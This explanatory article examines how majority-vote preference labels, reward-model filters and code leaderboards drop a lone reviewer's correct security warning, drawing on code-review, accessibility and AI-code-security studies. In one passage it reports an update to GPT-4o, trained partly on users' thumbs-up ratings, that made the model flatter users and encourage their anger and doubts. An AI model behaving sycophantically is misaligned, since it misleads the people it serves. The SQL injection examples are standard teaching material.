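# How preference aggregation loses correct security warnings, and how to keep them

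## What is lost when one security reviewer is outvoted?

Preference aggregation combines several reviewers' judgements into one label, ranking or score. AI developers use it to decide which of two answers a model should learn to give, and which of two models writes better code. The reviewers may be people or AI judges, which are language models that rate model output. Aggregation works well when all the reviewers can see what they are judging and their mistakes are unrelated. It works badly for security flaws because often only one or two reviewers know what to look for, and a rule that follows the majority treats their correct warning as an outlier.

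Suppose five reviewers compare two answers to a request for a login function. Answer A is short and works. It builds its database query by joining `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '`, whatever the visitor typed as a name, and the rest of the query, which includes the password check. In many databases, two dashes begin a comment. A visitor who types `admin' --` as the name closes the quotation early and turns the password check into a comment, so the database returns the administrator's record. This attack is called SQL injection. Answer B is longer, but it sends the query and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Four reviewers prefer A. The fifth prefers B and writes a flag (a report that an answer has a specific defect) saying that anyone can log in to A as the administrator through the name field.

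The example is invented, but the pattern is easy to find in public data. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues labelled Java security code on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers vote on each other's answers. The 644 insecure answer posts they identified had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the 785 secure ones. Of the 536 accepted answers they examined, which askers had marked as best, 239 were insecure. Exposure probably explains part of the gap in scores, since the insecure posts also drew about twice as many views. Either way, readers could not have used the votes to identify the secure code.

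### How the judgements are collected and used

The simplest use of the five votes is to label data. The dataset stores the two answers as a preference pair with A marked as the winner, often without the vote count. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that major public preference datasets either rely on a single annotator or merge several annotators' judgments into one consensus label. Anyone who later uses a merged label cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or split three to two.

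*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses votes to rank models. On its platform, a user sends a request to two anonymous models, runs both programs, and then chooses A, B, a tie or "both bad". The researchers turned 4,731 of these votes into a leaderboard by fitting a strength to each model, so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. On this leaderboard, the model that wrote the injectable login would collect four wins and one loss. Users could also vote on optional categories, but the ones the paper names (correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design) don't include security or accessibility. The researchers also scored AI judges by how well they matched the human choices, so a judge that spotted the injection and chose B would lose a mark.

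Preference data has its widest effect when it is used for training. A reward model learns from preference pairs to score answers, and its scores are then used to train another model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 such comparisons, 8,857 of them about code. The code annotators had to have work experience in software engineering. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. After training against a reward model built from the English part of the dataset, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests.

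### The vote, the reason and the severity

Suppose five reviewers compare the two answers in the login example using the HelpSteer3 procedure. Annotators rate correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, with no separate rating for security. If they consider two answers tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Four reviewers who see two working functions would be more or less following the guidelines if they gave scores of −1, −1, −1 and −2 in favour of A. The fifth sees a major mistake in A and none in B, for which the guidelines prescribe +3.

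Of those five ratings, Wang and colleagues average only the three that agree most, here −1, −1 and −1. The pair therefore trains the reward model to treat the injectable login as slightly better. The average of all five ratings is −0.4, which rounds to zero. Had they used that average, the pair would have been left out, because they exclude zeros from reward-model training.

The filter has a sensible purpose, since more than 6,400 annotators took part and some will have been careless or confused. But it also raises the measured agreement. Agreement is very high for the code subset (a weighted kappa of 0.897, where 1 is perfect), which the researchers attribute partly to the filter, so the figure is weak evidence that the annotators were right. The quality checks for the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), went further and could remove the work of annotators who consistently had low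 agreement with others. A security specialist would probably pass that check, because they agree with everyone else on most ordinary items, but they might fail it in a batch full of security-sensitive code.

In HelpSteer3, a single annotator can remove a pair by rating it "neither response is valid." That doesn't help the fifth reviewer, because B is fine and a false rating would discard the useful comparison along with the bad label.

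The reviewer's written reason is also lost, but less visibly. Wang and colleagues trained their standard reward models on the preference number and used the written justifications for a keyword count. Words about correctness appeared in 55.1% of the code justifications and words about length or detail in 38.0%, but the keyword list contains no security terms. Even a warning that readers can see may not affect an answer's score. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found that insecure answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than insecure answers without one. I suspect this is because popular answers attract more readers, some of whom notice the flaw, and not because warnings raise scores.

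Severity is lost because most preference records have no field for it. A win in a ranking counts once, whether the voter liked the colours or found that the other program left its database exposed. BigCodeArena codes "both bad" the same way as a tie, so two dangerous programs get the same result as two excellent ones. The HelpSteer3 scale records strength of preference, but its filter drops a +3 among several −1s.

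Something similar happened outside code in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small-scale tests with users went well, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, then began to withdraw it within days because the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company has since called the launch the wrong decision. The testers' objection was vague, though, and nobody had named sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The fifth reviewer of the login function gave a warning that is much easier to act on, because it includes a specific input that anyone can try in a minute, as long as that sentence is kept.

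### Programs that pass the demonstration

SQL injection is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Two other kinds of defect get lost in much the same way.

An unsafe default is a setting that leaves people exposed unless somebody changes it. For example, a program that connects to its server with certificate checks switched off will transfer data normally, but it will also accept an impostor's server. Fischer and colleagues examined 505 Stack Overflow posts on encrypted connections and found that 355 suggested insecure solutions, such as code that trusts all certificates. Defaults matter more with AI-written code because, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), the generator's default is what ships if the human supplies no security requirement. The fault can even lie outside the program itself. *VibeGuard* (2026) discusses a leak from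 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which the application code was fine but the packaging configuration was at fault.

An accessibility failure shuts out some users, typically people with disabilities. For example, a sign-in button made from a plain page element with a click handler works with a mouse, but keyboard users cannot reach it and a screen reader does not announce it as a button.

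All of these programs work in a demonstration but fail under attack or for some users. Zhuo and colleagues built their platform on the sound observation that people misjudge code they have only read. Running the code exposes crashes and broken layouts, but it exposes none of the defects above unless the reviewer thinks to type a quotation mark, present a false certificate or navigate without a mouse. Few reviewers do. When developers compared secure and vulnerable code in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the result for 73.9% of the pairs was "equally secure".

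### When the minority is right, and when nobody is wrong

A lone dissenter may know more than the others, want something different, or have misread the question. For the login function, reviewers can test the dissenter's warning by entering the malicious username and checking who gets logged in. The four reviewers who chose A as the better login missed something, and their majority does not make A secure.

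For comparison, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Both answers make sense within their own history, so a vote that keeps only one discards a good answer. Twenty Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people assigned to each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts, at least two different answers were each approved by two of the three. The researchers deliberately chose value-laden topics, so this 79% doesn't show how often this happens in general, let alone in code.

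Researchers disagree about which code preferences can be verified objectively. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) class correctness, security and code smell (signs of poor design) as preferences with an objectively verifiable best solution, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness as preferences without one. Liu and colleagues count efficiency as verifiable, because they can compare the processor instructions that two programs use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because although it is hard to prove that no faster program exists, a reviewer comparing two programs only needs to know which of them is faster. For aggregation, the useful test is whether some check would settle the particular comparison.

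The evidence reviewers cite can also help show why they disagree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts that some annotators had labelled hateful and others merely offensive. Annotators who chose different labels often highlighted overlapping words as their reason, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it was bad enough to count as hateful. In the login example, by contrast, the fifth reviewer points to a line of code whose danger the others never considered. Such evidence is only a clue, because the researchers concede that three annotators per post are too few to rule out plain mistakes.

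Much of the writing on disagreement doesn't clearly account for the fifth reviewer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to resolve noise, which obscures the true label, and to record signal, which reflects beliefs and experience. By that definition, the four votes for A in the login example are the noise, so a researcher who treats outliers as noise will delete the correct rating.

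When reviewers disagree about a checkable fact, somebody should run the check and use the result instead of the vote. Keeping the split would be a mistake, because training on a label of "80% A, 20% B" still favors the injectable login. When reviewers disagree about values, there is no check to run, and an expert ruling or a one-person veto replaces the majority's taste with one person's. In that case, it makes sense to keep the spread of opinion or several acceptable answers.

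Some disagreements involve both a checkable fact and a judgment about priorities. Suppose answer B also requires a six-digit code from the user's phone at every login. Four reviewers find this tiresome. The fifth objects that without it, a stolen password is enough to open the account, which is true and easy to check. Whether the protection is worth the inconvenience depends on the product, and the answer will differ between a bank and a recipe collection. The code may also expire before a slow typist or a screen-reader user can enter it, which would make the security measure an accessibility failure. It seems best to record the missing protection as a fact and let whoever is responsible for the product decide whether to require it, preferably before the review begins. Once the requirement is in writing, reviewers can check whether an answer meets it.

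### Measuring a reviewer

A confident flag can be wrong, so any rule for handling flags depends on how often reviewers catch real defects and how often they raise false alarms. Here are invented results for one reviewer who checks 1,000 answers for SQL injection.

| | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

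Sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the reviewer leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all answers that have the defect, 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Of this reviewer's 150 flags, 60 (40%) are correct. If the base rate of flawed answers drops to 1% and the reviewer's skill stays the same, the reviewer finds 6 of the 10 flawed answers and raises 99 false alarms, so fewer than 6% of the flags are correct. After that many false alarms, a team will understandably be inclined to ignore the next flag.

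Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these numbers. The reviewer in the table judges 870 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a reviewer who never flags anything would judge 900 correctly but catch no injections.

A reviewer's sensitivity also varies with the kind of defect. Someone who catches nine in ten injection flaws may never notice a button that keyboard users cannot reach. The expert minority, the few reviewers who can recognise a defect that most others miss, therefore differs from one kind of defect to another.

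## How many reviewers notice a flaw, and what becomes of their objections?

Researchers can measure how often reviewers notice flaws by planting known ones in code and counting the reviewers who report them. The results vary widely with the flaw. In two experiments, between 3% and 65% of the reviewers who started with no hint about security caught a planted vulnerability.

Even people who know they are looking for vulnerabilities miss some. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in another visitor's browser), and cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a request). None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate.

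Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they speak up. A developer who reports every slightly suspicious line will have high sensitivity and low specificity, without knowing more than a colleague who reports only what they are sure of. Anyone who identifies experts by counting the real flaws they find will also pick some developers who are just quicker to report.

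### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether reviewers do better when a flaw looks like a textbook example. They asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. They did not mention security. For 80 participants, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database query, the same mistake as in the login example. For the other 66, it let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would be paid for them.

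Both flaws come from failing to check what a user typed, and participants could see all the code they needed to spot either one. Of the 80 participants who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed code with the unchecked number found that flaw. People who found the injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. People who found the unchecked number more often described a habit of checking every input.

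The login example therefore slightly understates how many careful reviewers would notice the flaw, since most developers reviewing code carefully would probably catch the injection. The holiday flaw is a more realistic example of a flaw that only one reviewer in five sees.

The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found. Those participants were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, so carelessness doesn't explain why participants missed it.

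Next, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the remaining 28, 13 found the injection, and of the remaining 52, 7 found the unchecked number. One participant explained, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness." But 60 people still missed the flaw. Some who reviewed the code with the unchecked number thought the ordinary bug was the vulnerability, and some who reviewed the code with the injection didn't know that such code was dangerous.

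It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the warning, because everybody who looked again also had more time with the code. The warning was also unrealistically strong, since reviewers at work are rarely told that the code definitely contains a flaw.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

A later experiment avoids both problems. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups and gave them all the same 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security issues and were given a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three also got a general checklist of 22 items, and another got a checklist of seven items chosen to fit the code.

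The code had two flaws. If saving a new user failed, the program wrote the database query, including the user's personal details, to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Found the error log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
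| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper reports that the instruction, which was a few sentences long, made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed. In percentages, the group without instructions found 12% of the flaws it could have found, and the other three groups together found 54%, about four and a half times as much.

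The checklists made no significant difference beyond that, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. One likely reason is that a reviewer can use a checklist to find the right line and still not know what is wrong with it. Someone who has never heard that MD5 is broken may read an item about weak algorithms, look at the code and move on. Still, groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a gain of several percentage points from the checklists.

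Because the researchers assigned people at random, the table also gives a rough idea of why reviewers miss flaws. Out of 100 reviewers, about 21 would flag MD5 unasked, another 40 would flag it if asked to look for security problems, and 39 would still miss it. For the error log, the numbers are 3, 43 and 54. These estimates are loose because the group without instructions had only 33 people, so the 21 could plausibly be anything from about 11 to 38.

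So reviewers who notice a flaw are sometimes in the minority only because the others are paying attention to something else. Most of these reviewers could recognise the MD5 problem, but few did so until asked. More than half, however, missed the problem in the error log even when asked. The only person who found it without being asked worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. One participant who missed it said they had concentrated on structure and readability, but would probably have missed it anyway.

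Annotators who produce preference data usually work without such an instruction, as those for HelpSteer3 did. Comparing two short answers is a different task from reviewing a 160-line change, so the percentages won't carry over exactly, but annotators probably don't notice many flaws that nobody asked them to look for.

Asking also has limits, as the many "equally secure" results in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest. The instruction may well have produced some extra false alarms, since the developers in the 2013 experiment who found more real flaws also reported more false ones. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it counts only the two planted flaws and not the sound lines that the instructed reviewers flagged.

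Developers seem to overestimate how much attention they pay to security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what kinds of issues they focus on in code review, nine mentioned security. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Some of the 111 may not have thought to list it the first time, but the experiments suggest that many don't think of it during the review either.

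Employers give these reviewers little reason to look for security flaws. Although 126 respondents worked for companies or projects that expect developers to ensure security, 122 said they got no recognition for secure code reviews. Two-thirds said their company provided no security training. The difficulty they mentioned most often was a lack of training and knowledge, which is consistent with the finding that 39% of reviewers miss MD5 even when they are looking.

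### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

In the survey for *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), 80.6% of respondents said they often review AI-generated code, and 40% said they distinguish between reviewing code from a language model and reviewing code from a person. But these figures are self-reported, as was the claim by 111 developers that they always consider security.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people review code they believe an AI wrote. Participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, in which the researchers had planted faults. People had written the original code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but gave it the same scrutiny. If that holds elsewhere, telling reviewers that a program is AI-generated is a poor substitute for telling them what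 to look for.

The results were more worrying in another experiment, *Beware EviLLM* (2026), where 17 of 21 people working with AI coding help let both planted vulnerabilities through, and only two reported anything odd. People who more often considered that the help might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws, but 21 participants are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

When writing code, AI models can also overlook flaws that they are evidently able to recognise in a review. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs that language models had written and a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. The models correctly identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable.

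The comparison with human reviewers is limited because all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The experiment measures the models' sensitivity but not their specificity. It also doesn't test an AI judge that has to choose the better of two answers. If such a judge behaves like the developers in the 2022 experiment, it will fail to apply some of its knowledge when the prompt doesn't mention security.

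### Whether more reviewers help

A team could try to make up for low sensitivity by adding reviewers. Open-source developers often cite "Linus's law", the idea that with enough people looking at the code, every bug becomes easy to find. If reviewers work independently and each has some chance of noticing a flaw, adding another reviewer raises the chance that somebody notices it. In practice, reviewers can see that others are also looking, and may rely on them to find flaws.

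*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. These counts don't give a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately. The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a defect was caught. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before were more likely to catch a defect, but those who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss one.

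The researchers call that last result surprising. People who review a great deal may have less time for each change, or projects may give them the most difficult ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that a long record of reviewing is a poor way to identify someone who will spot a vulnerability.

An analysis of 159,254 code reviews from the Chromium browser found that files with more reviewers were more likely to turn out to have vulnerabilities after release, even after allowing for file size. Projects probably send their riskiest code to more people, and those files would have more vulnerabilities anyway, so I wouldn't conclude that reviewers make code less secure. The analysis also found fewer vulnerabilities in files whose reviewers had taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes. This suggests adding a reviewer with that experience, not just any reviewer.

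In Chromium OS, whether reviewers noticed a defect also depended heavily on its kind. They caught all 53 uses of dangerous functions in the dataset and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly, but only 9 of 81 flaws in input validation and 8 of 66 in access control. Paul and colleagues think this is because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from a few lines, whereas recognising an access control flaw may require understanding how several parts of the program fit together.

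Some of the contrast probably comes from how they built the dataset. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 keywords, including the names of several dangerous functions, so they were especially likely to find reviews that caught those functions. They took the missed flaws from a security bug tracker, which wouldn't list a dangerous function that never caused trouble.

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examines OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. Errors in handling memory buffers accounted for 21% of known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and 29% in PHP, but only about 4% and 3% of the security concerns that reviewers raised. In the Chromium OS dataset, by contrast, reviewers caught 42 of the 58 buffer errors. What reviewers miss seems to depend on the project as well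 as the type of defect, so it would help a team to look at its own past vulnerabilities before deciding which specialists it needs.

### When accessibility experts disagree

Accessibility evaluators have the advantage of a published standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), with criteria that a web page passes or fails. For criteria that need human judgement, the target was for at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators to agree.

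In *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?*, Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper (2012) asked 25 experienced evaluators to check four web pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0. The evaluators almost never reached 80% agreement. Average agreement was 70% to 75%, and the error rate was about 29%.

Trained novices agreed with each other as much as the experienced evaluators did, but their results were 6–13% less valid. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the two groups were equally good. Preference annotators who agree may likewise miss the same flaws.

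In *The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods* (2011), 19 experts and 57 non-experts looked for barriers that would affect particular groups, such as blind users or people with motor impairments. Three experts were enough to find all the problems, while it took 14 non-experts. The 14 find everything only if every problem that any of them reports is kept, because a barrier that only one of them finds would lose a vote among them.

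Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016), in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, tested whether evaluators do better when they talk to each other. Each of 20 students assessed a page alone, then met with a randomly chosen partner to settle their differences and write a joint assessment. The overall share of correct ratings barely changed, from 59.2% to 60.0%. The pairs found more of the true problems than individuals had, but they still missed 35% of them.

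In an earlier study with novices, the researchers had combined two people's separate reports, keeping every problem that either person found. The combined reports missed only 22% of the problems, and the share of reported problems that were real fell slightly, from 56% for individuals to 54%. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in the two studies. But discussion could do worse because a joint report may leave out a real problem that one partner noticed if the other isn't convinced.

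Discussion can also make people overconfident. Brajnik and colleagues describe an older usability study in which 11 experts inspected a website separately and then discussed their findings. The overlap between those findings averaged only 9%, yet the experts felt that they agreed.

For all of the WCAG results, the researchers treated the most common answer among the experienced evaluators as correct. If only one evaluator noticed a real barrier, they would have scored that as a mistake. The experiments can therefore show how often novices depart from the expert consensus, but not how often a lone expert was right.

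Brajnik and colleagues cite Power and colleagues, who found that the WCAG 2.0 criteria covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered. So an evaluator who applied the guidelines perfectly could still pass a page that a blind person would struggle to use.

### What happens after someone objects

When a reviewer notices a flaw and comments on it, the comment may not look much like a security warning. Charoenwet and colleagues read random samples of 400 review comments from OpenSSL and 400 from PHP. In the OpenSSL sample, 84 comments mentioned a coding weakness, meaning a fault that can lead to a security problem, but only 4 explicitly mentioned a vulnerability. In the PHP sample, the counts were 67 and 2. One OpenSSL reviewer, for example, wrote that "bad things will happen" if the program freed an object too early.

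A search for the security keywords used in earlier research returned only 16 comments from the OpenSSL sample and 13 from the PHP sample. Searching annotators' written reasons for words such as "vulnerability" and "attack" would likewise miss most of their flags.

The researchers ranked 135,560 comments by similarity to descriptions of known weaknesses and read the top 6,146. They then traced what happened to 309 security concerns.

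| What happened to the concern | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| The author fixed it in the same change | 70 (37%) | 45 (37%) |
| The author tried to fix it, but the change was not accepted | 8 (4%) | 3 (2%) |
| People agreed to fix it in a separate change | 20 (11%) | 22 (18%) |
| People acknowledged it but could not agree on a solution | 36 (19%) | 22 (18%) |
| Discussion showed that it was a false concern | 25 (13%) | 10 (8%) |
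| People accepted it as a design choice | 24 (13%) | 8 (7%) |
| Nobody responded, or the discussion moved on | 5 (3%) | 11 (9%) |
| Total | 188 | 121 |

This is a fairly good record compared with a preference vote. Only 16 of the 309 concerns went without a response, and more than a third led to an immediate fix. A review comment stays attached to the code, and the author usually has to respond to it. If the dataset keeps only the winning answer, it drops the fifth reviewer's objection to the login function, and nobody has to respond to it.

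The most troubling cases are the 58 concerns that people could not agree how to handle. Maintainers merged the code anyway in 16 of the 36 OpenSSL cases and 7 of the 22 PHP cases, with no evidence that anyone had dealt with the concern. These 23 cases make up about 7% of all the concerns. In one of them, a reviewer questioned how OpenSSL authenticated certificates. The other reviewers and the author agreed that the concern was valid but disagreed about how to address it, and the maintainers merged the code unchanged.

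That warning failed because people treated whether there was a problem and what to do about it as a single decision. They had no answer to the second question, so the code went through even though no majority had rejected the warning.

Promises of a later fix are also uncertain. Maintainers merged the original change in 23 of the 42 cases where people had agreed to make the fix elsewhere, and the researchers couldn't confirm that all the promised fixes were made. Some delays are reasonable, for example when the weakness was already in the code and fixing it would make the current change too large. But somebody then has to keep track of it after the review closes.

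The table doesn't measure how often reviewers' warnings are correct, because the researchers removed comments they considered irrelevant, ambiguous or not legitimate security concerns before tracing the rest. The 35 false concerns therefore underestimate the false alarms that authors have to deal with. The concerns in the table were also relatively clear, and vaguer warnings may well fare worse.

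## How often does AI-generated code work and still fail on security, defaults or accessibility?

The reviewers in those experiments missed flaws that researchers had planted, but AI models also write such flaws unprompted. In one 2026 study, the newest flagship models wrote a program that worked but failed a security test in 13% to 28% of attempts. Other tests give much higher figures, partly because they set different tasks and look for flaws in different ways.

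### Scanners, inspection and paired tests

The easiest way to check code is with a static scanner, which reads a program without running it and reports patterns that match its rules, such as a database query built by joining strings. It can check thousands of programs quickly, but it misses any flaw that matches no rule and sometimes flags safe code. Manual inspection can catch flaws that no rule describes, but it is slow and depends on what the inspector knows. The third method uses two tests, one that runs the program normally and one that attacks it.

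The method used to check code can reverse the conclusion about its security. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the creators of SecurityEval, an early security benchmark, checked code from the GitHub Copilot assistant. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The inspectors were looking for a particular weakness, so ordinary reviewers would probably have found fewer. Some scanners also do better, such as the one built for another benchmark, CyberSecEval, which caught 79% of the flaws that people had labelled by hand.

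Scanners also don't check whether code works, so an empty function would pass. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for making models write safer code and found that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work. They also report that static scanners overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. That range partly reflects a strict standard, since a program counted as secure and working only if the scanners, the executable tests and an AI judge all approved it, so one false alarm was enough to fail a good program.

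### One task, tested twice

CWEval, the benchmark behind several of the 2026 results, tests each answer for both functionality and security. It has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. For each task, the model gets the start of a source file, with the function's name and inputs, the imports it may use, and a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Each task also comes with two reference answers, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both, so a secure answer is known to exist.

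*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task that asks for a JavaScript function to store values from a user in an HTTP response header. Headers are lines of text that a server sends to the browser before the page. If an attacker supplies a language code followed by a line break and a line that sets a cookie, a function that copies this value unchanged can send the browser a second header that the attacker wrote.

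The functional test checks that the function keeps valid values, such as the language list `en-US,en;q=0.9`. The security test supplies a value crafted to smuggle in an extra line. Al Mamun and Uddin gave the task to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), five times in each of three ways:

- With the ordinary prompt, the model copied the value straight into the header. All five attempts worked and all five were vulnerable.
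- With relevant entries from the CWE catalogue added to the prompt, four of the five attempts failed in the opposite way. They blocked the attack, but they accepted only a single language code and so rejected the valid list.
- With SecGent, the researchers' own system, which also writes tests and uses them to repair the code, four of the five attempts rejected line breaks, kept everything else, and passed both tests.

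A scanner that checks only for the header flaw would not have flagged the second version, even though that version would break the site for anyone who reads two languages.

A program that passes the security test may still have some other flaw, because the test tries only one kind of attack. Failing the test doesn't always mean that a finished website would be exploitable, because many web frameworks refuse header values that contain line breaks, so the attack might fail at a later step. CWEval measures whether the function itself is safe, which is also what a reviewer comparing two short answers has to judge.

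### What newer and larger models score

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to follow 32 models from seven developers (Google, OpenAI and five makers of open-weight models) over three successive versions. They collected 100 attempts at every task from every model, 380,800 programs in all, using the prompts that don't ask for secure code. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

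*False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (Ren, 2026) defines "false security confidence" as a program that works but is insecure, and proposes measuring it as a share of working programs only. This share is more useful to reviewers, who are unlikely to be fooled by programs that crash. The paper contains no measurements, but the results for Google's models show what difference the choice of denominator makes. Some of these figures are approximate because they come from the reported changes between versions.

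| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and passes the security test | about 38% | 66% |
| Works but fails the security test | about 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of the working programs | about 44% | about 30% |

Google made almost no progress on the gap in two years, and the small change isn't statistically significant. Ren's measure improved considerably, meaning that a working program became more likely to be secure. Both results hold because the newer model solves many tasks that the older one couldn't, but some of its extra solutions are insecure, so the number of working but insecure programs stays about the same.

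Al Mamun and Uddin found that, with ordinary prompts, 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models failed CWEval's security test, which is close to the newer Gemini figure.

In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first flagship did. Open-weight models were not systematically worse than proprietary ones. In 13 of 22 comparisons, a developer's smaller, cheaper model had about the same gap as its flagship. The smaller model did worse in eight of the other nine. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent small model, had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

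Some flaws hardly improved, which these averages don't show. Nearly every model failed to prevent the header task's weakness and log injection, where a program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. The models often write such code even though fixing it takes a single step. GPT-5 was a partial exception on headers. More than half of its working programs were secure, but OpenAI's next version lost some of that gain.

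Newer models also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. In one task, the older models searched for the caller's exact text, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated that text as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This makes the search more powerful, but an attacker can supply a pattern that takes so long to match that it ties up the program. A reviewer comparing the two versions might well prefer the newer one for its extra feature.

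CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. That would make the improvement look larger than it is, but it wouldn't explain the remaining failures. Results for a single weakness are less certain than the overall gap because some weaknesses have only one or two tasks.

### Why other tests give different answers

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) describes an experiment with much worse results, which tested four models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models' answers worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. So more than half of the working answers were insecure. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the research but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions.

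This experiment also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model scored at most 36% here, compared with 66% on CWEval. The difference must come from the tasks and the way they were run, so a figure for "how often AI code is insecure" means little without the name of the test. All of these benchmarks also use tasks selected to give a model the opportunity to make a particular mistake. Plenty of ordinary programming work, such as sorting a list, doesn't present that opportunity.

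Larger programs have more room for security flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete server applications and testers run attacks on the ones that work. The attacks succeed against around half of the working applications.

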